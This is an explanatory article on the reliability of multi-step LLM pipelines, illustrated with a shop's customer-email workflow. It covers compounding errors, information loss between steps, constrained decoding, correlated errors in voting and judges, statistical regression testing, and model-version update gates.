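If a pipeline has five independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. Longer pipelines need far more accurate steps to be as reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that when each step is 99% accurate, a pipeline succeeds 90.4% of the time with 10 steps and 36.6% with 100.

Real steps are seldom independent, because some emails are harder than others. Suppose each step is right on 99% of easy emails, four-fifths of the total, and on 79% of hard ones. Each step still averages 95%, but the pipeline now succeeds 82% of the time, because failures often fall on the same email. This overlap helps a chain of steps but weakens a check, since the checker tends to fail on the same hard emails as the steps it checks.

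Later steps can also correct earlier mistakes. If the drafting prompt includes the customer's email, the model may offer a new kettle even after the classifier has wrongly chosen "refund". Recovering from half of the classifier's errors would raise the pipeline's success rate from 77% to 79%.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured both effects in a pipeline that writes financial reports. One model extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes the report and a fourth reviews it. The researchers altered 346 figures just after the first step and counted how many errors survived in the final report. With no checks, 60.7% survived, so later steps corrected or dropped the rest. With a check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with checks at all three handoffs, 16.2% did.

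The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors individually and 76.9% together, so the second and third checks added only 1.5 percentage points to the first. If the checks had been independent, together they would have caught about 89%.

The result for the end check is less informative than it looks, because no step remained to act on what it found, while the handoff checks passed corrections to the next model. In another of Singh and Pawar's experiments, a similar check detected 67% of the altered figures at the last stage, so an end check that could send a report back might do much better. All these checks compared the text with known correct figures, which many systems lack. Without such figures, GPT-4o detected 72% of the errors after the first step and 51% after the last. The shop has an order record, so it can check the order number and price as soon as they appear.

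### What the next step cannot see

Multiplying success rates also misestimates a pipeline's reliability when developers have tested each step on clean input, because in the pipeline a step receives the previous step's output, which may leave out something important.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *The Decomposition Tax*, using mathematics problems and 21 open models. They compared a four-step pipeline in which each step received only the previous step's output with a version in which each step also received the original problem. Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. That was the largest gap in the main tests, but 17 of 20 models showed a clear loss on the same benchmark. Adding a copy of the problem with nearly all its words blanked out did not help, so the benefit came from the problem's content, not the prompt's length.

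In the shop's pipeline, the classifier might pass on only "refund; kettle; cracked lid", leaving out the customer's request for a replacement. No improvement to the drafting prompt can recover that request, but passing the original email to every step avoids the loss. If only one step can receive the original input, the best choice in the tests was the step just after the handoff that loses information. On one pipeline, showing Gemma-3-12B the original problem at that step recovered 23.5 of a possible 25 points of accuracy, while showing it one step earlier lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

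A single call to Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems, more than either version of the four-step pipeline, so it is worth testing a one-prompt version before dividing a task. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) similarly found that pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model.

### Output contracts and constrained decoding

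A contract between two steps specifies the form the first step's output must take so that the second can read it. The shop's last step might have to produce an `action` that is "replace", "refund" or "escalate", an `order_id` of eight digits, and an `amount` that is a number. Ordinary code can reject a record that breaks these rules. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing such a record by removing every token that would break the form.

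An early system of this kind was LMQL, a language that mixes prompt text, Python code and constraints on what the model may write. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) introduced it in *Prompting Is Programming*. Before each token, LMQL builds a mask $m$, with $m_t = 1$ for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one. It then rescales the remaining probabilities:

$$P_C(t) = \frac{m_t\, P(t)}{\sum_{t'} m_{t'}\, P(t')}$$

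If the only permitted answer is "Stephen Hawking" and the model has written "Steph", the mask leaves only tokens that begin the remaining text, "en Hawking". For the kettle, suppose that each possible action is a single token:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| replace | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| exchange | 0.30 | 0 |
| refund | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Replace | 0.10 | 0 |

A person would understand "exchange", but the payment software would reject it. The mask prevents that failure but leaves a 25% chance of a refund the customer didn't want. The list of actions also needs "escalate", because without it the model has to choose one of the others even when the right action is unclear.

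LMQL removes only tokens that are certain to break a rule. When a violation becomes certain only later in the text, LMQL has to go back and try another continuation. On the models of the time, LMQL cut costs by 26% to 85% compared with generating text in chunks and cutting off what didn't fit.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer constrained decoding as a built-in option. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that each supports only part of JSON Schema, the standard way to describe the structure of a JSON record. None of the extractions from company filings, which used a schema of 369 fields, were valid.

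A record can have the right form and still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.3% of GPT-5.4's records satisfied the schema, but only 79.8% of their values were correct and only 46.9% of the records were correct throughout. The scoring was strict and counted "United States" as wrong where the reference was "American", but payment software can also require an exact match for an order number. The shop's contract should therefore include rules about content that code can check, such as that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the price paid.

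### Whether a required format lowers quality

A system can ask for a format in the prompt, enforce it with a mask, or do both. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the request and the mask separately on mathematics, science and logic questions. All six open models lost accuracy on average when they had to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by 1.6.

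Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when asked for an output format, and enforcing JSON did not hurt them on average. But enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59.4 points, so a model that handles one enforced format well may fail badly with another.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let $y^*$ be the correct answer. Then

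$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad Z^* \le 1$$

where $Z^*$ is the product, over the tokens of $y^*$, of the total probability of the tokens the mask permits at each position. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot lower the result. In their tests, masks on the answer also usually raised accuracy, especially when they included facts about it, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

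The proof requires that the mask permits the correct answer and does not constrain the reasoning. A mask that applies from the first token may stop a model from reasoning before it answers. This may explain a conflicting result in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), in which enforcing JSON lowered the score of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3.

It is safest to let the model reason and answer freely, then use a second call to convert the answer to the required format. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to write in LaTeX, its writing quality fell by 6.8 points in a single pass but by only 0.5 when it wrote first and formatted afterwards. The shop's pipeline already works this way, since the drafting step makes the decision and the JSON step only records it. If one call has to do both jobs, the schema can list the reasons field before the action field.

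### Voting, retries and checkers

Redundancy means spending extra calls so that one mistake doesn't decide the result. The simplest form is a majority vote. If three classifiers are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each call succeeds 95% of the time and calls fail independently, taking the majority answer from three calls raises a step's success rate to 99.3%. Doing this at all five steps would raise the pipeline's success rate from 77% to 96%, but would take 15 calls instead of 5.

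Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose all three classifiers get the same 4% of inputs wrong, and only their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then right 96.0% of the time, and the five-step pipeline succeeds 81% of the time with the same 15 calls.

Measurements suggest that shared errors are common. A standard formula converts $n$ voters with an average error correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

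$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged other models' answers. By this formula, the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully beat its best member. Choosing better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

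A vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Voting suits classification, where answers can match exactly. For a written reply, the shop can use a checker and ask for a new draft when a draft fails the check. Suppose 950 of 1,000 drafts are good and 50 are bad. The checker flags 40 of the bad drafts and, by mistake, 38 of the good ones. If 95% of the new drafts are good, about 986 replies end up good. This takes 2,078 calls (1,000 drafts, 1,000 checks and 78 new drafts), compared with 3,000 for writing three drafts of every reply.

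But if a draft failed because the email was confusing, a new draft may fail too. If new attempts fix only 30% of the bad drafts, about 960 replies end up good, a gain of one percentage point for twice the calls. A retry is more likely to help if its prompt includes the reason for the failure.

Replacing the checker with another kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built specifically to make judgments and found that they erred largely in the same places as language models. A checker with different information is more likely to catch an error. Code that compares the draft with the order record will detect a wrong price even if every language model judges it plausible.

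### Testing when outputs vary

An ordinary software test needs only one run, but a test that calls a language model can pass on one run and fail on the next when nothing has changed. If a suite has 50 tests and each passes 99% of the time, all 50 will pass in only about 60% of runs. A rule that requires every test to pass would therefore reject an unchanged pipeline about 40% of the time.

Developers have to compare success rates instead, and small drops take many examples to detect. Let $p_b$ be the old success rate and $p_c$ the new one. The number of emails needed for each version is approximately

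$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c)\big]}{(p_b - p_c)^2}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, $z_\alpha$ is 1.64 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If the pipeline now succeeds on 95% of emails, the numbers are:

| New success rate | Emails per version |
|---|---|
| 85% | 110 |
| 90% | 340 |
| 93% | 1,740 |
| 94% | 6,400 |

Running both versions on the same emails and applying McNemar's test usually takes fewer emails. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this test to detect whether a model has got worse. With a large enough sample, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant, so *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a regression only if the drop is also larger than a minimum set in advance.

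Running 100 emails five times each shows how consistently the pipeline handles those 100, but is not a substitute for testing it on 500 different emails.

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after every change. *CASPER* (2026) recommends comparing results for groups of related cases, because single cases are too noisy and an overall average can hide a serious failure. Suppose warranty questions make up 5% of the shop's email and success on them falls from 95% to 60%. The overall success rate falls by less than 2 points, and detecting that change would take well over 1,000 emails. Testing each version on about 20 warranty emails would usually reveal the drop in warranty answers.

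Some tests don't need a reference answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests borrowing two methods from software engineering. Property-based testing checks rules that every output must obey, such as "no refund is larger than the price paid". Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding "Thanks in advance" to the kettle email should not change the decision.

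### Fixed versions and update gates

A supplier's model update can change every step at once. The shop can prevent many surprises by requesting a dated model version and switching to a new one only after it passes the shop's tests.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure for this. Developers first write down measurable requirements, then group their tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A gate then blocks the update for review if any group's results fall short of its requirement. The shop might require 95% correct decisions on refunds and no payments above the purchase price. 100 runs without an excessive payment show only that the true rate of such payments is probably below 3%, so the payment software should also enforce the purchase-price limit.

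Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Results were stable for database and authentication tasks but varied more for tasks with structured output. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its output in an extra object, which would break any later step that expected the original form. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suspected a hidden change by the supplier. A single failure is weak evidence of such a change, since identical prompts gave varying results in their other runs too.

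A fixed model version doesn't protect against faults in the supplier's servers. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to developers' interface. The shop should therefore run its test suite on a schedule as well as before updates.

Many projects skip even the basic precautions. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, scanned 692 open-source projects for coding practices that tend to cause trouble and found at least one in 73.5% of them. The most common were:

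| Practice | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No fixed model version | 55% |
| Temperature left at its default | 44% |
| No enforced structure where later code expects one | 44% |
| No limit on output length, waiting time or retries | 42% |
| No system message | 25% |

These figures are estimates from an automatic detector that reads one file at a time, so it can flag a call whose settings are in another file. In the paper's results table for hand-labelled files, 86% of its warnings were correct and it found 77% of the real cases. The temperature figure matters less now that several current models don't accept a temperature setting. Only 4.3% of files had a warning, so a project can often fix these problems by sending every model call through one shared module that sets the version and the limits.

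### How far a prompt resembles a program

Developers can keep prompts under version control, compare two versions, test them and return to an earlier one. They can also check a pipeline's structure before running it, as *PlanCompiler* (2026) does for pipelines of several steps, to rule out structural errors. Such a check could establish that the shop's JSON step will receive a decision, but not that a new kettle is the right decision.

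The comparison fails because prompts have no fixed semantics. A programming language defines what each line of a program does, but the effect of a sentence in a prompt can change with the model or with the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning template that worked well alone but stopped working in a longer prompt that also told the model to give its conclusion first.

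A small edit can also have a large effect elsewhere in the pipeline. In a three-step version of their mathematics pipeline, Bu and colleagues changed one step's instructions about what to pass on and how to write it. The table gives the accuracy that Gemma-3-12B lost because later steps could not see the original problem, in points:

| What the step passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
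| Quantities, the question and the relationships between quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Asking for a list instead of prose lowered the score by 2.5 points when the step kept the relationships and by 25 points when it didn't. A developer who tested only the edited step might approve the change because the list looked tidy.

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict such losses from the prompts alone. Before testing two new pipelines, they wrote down a rule for predicting which steps would lose accuracy, based on what one step passes on and what the next is allowed to do. Four of the rule's predictions differed from those of a simpler rule. Three were wrong, and the test of the fourth gave no usable result. They now locate losses by measuring one step at a time. So if the shop edits the classifier's prompt, it needs to retest all five steps, through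 to the JSON record.
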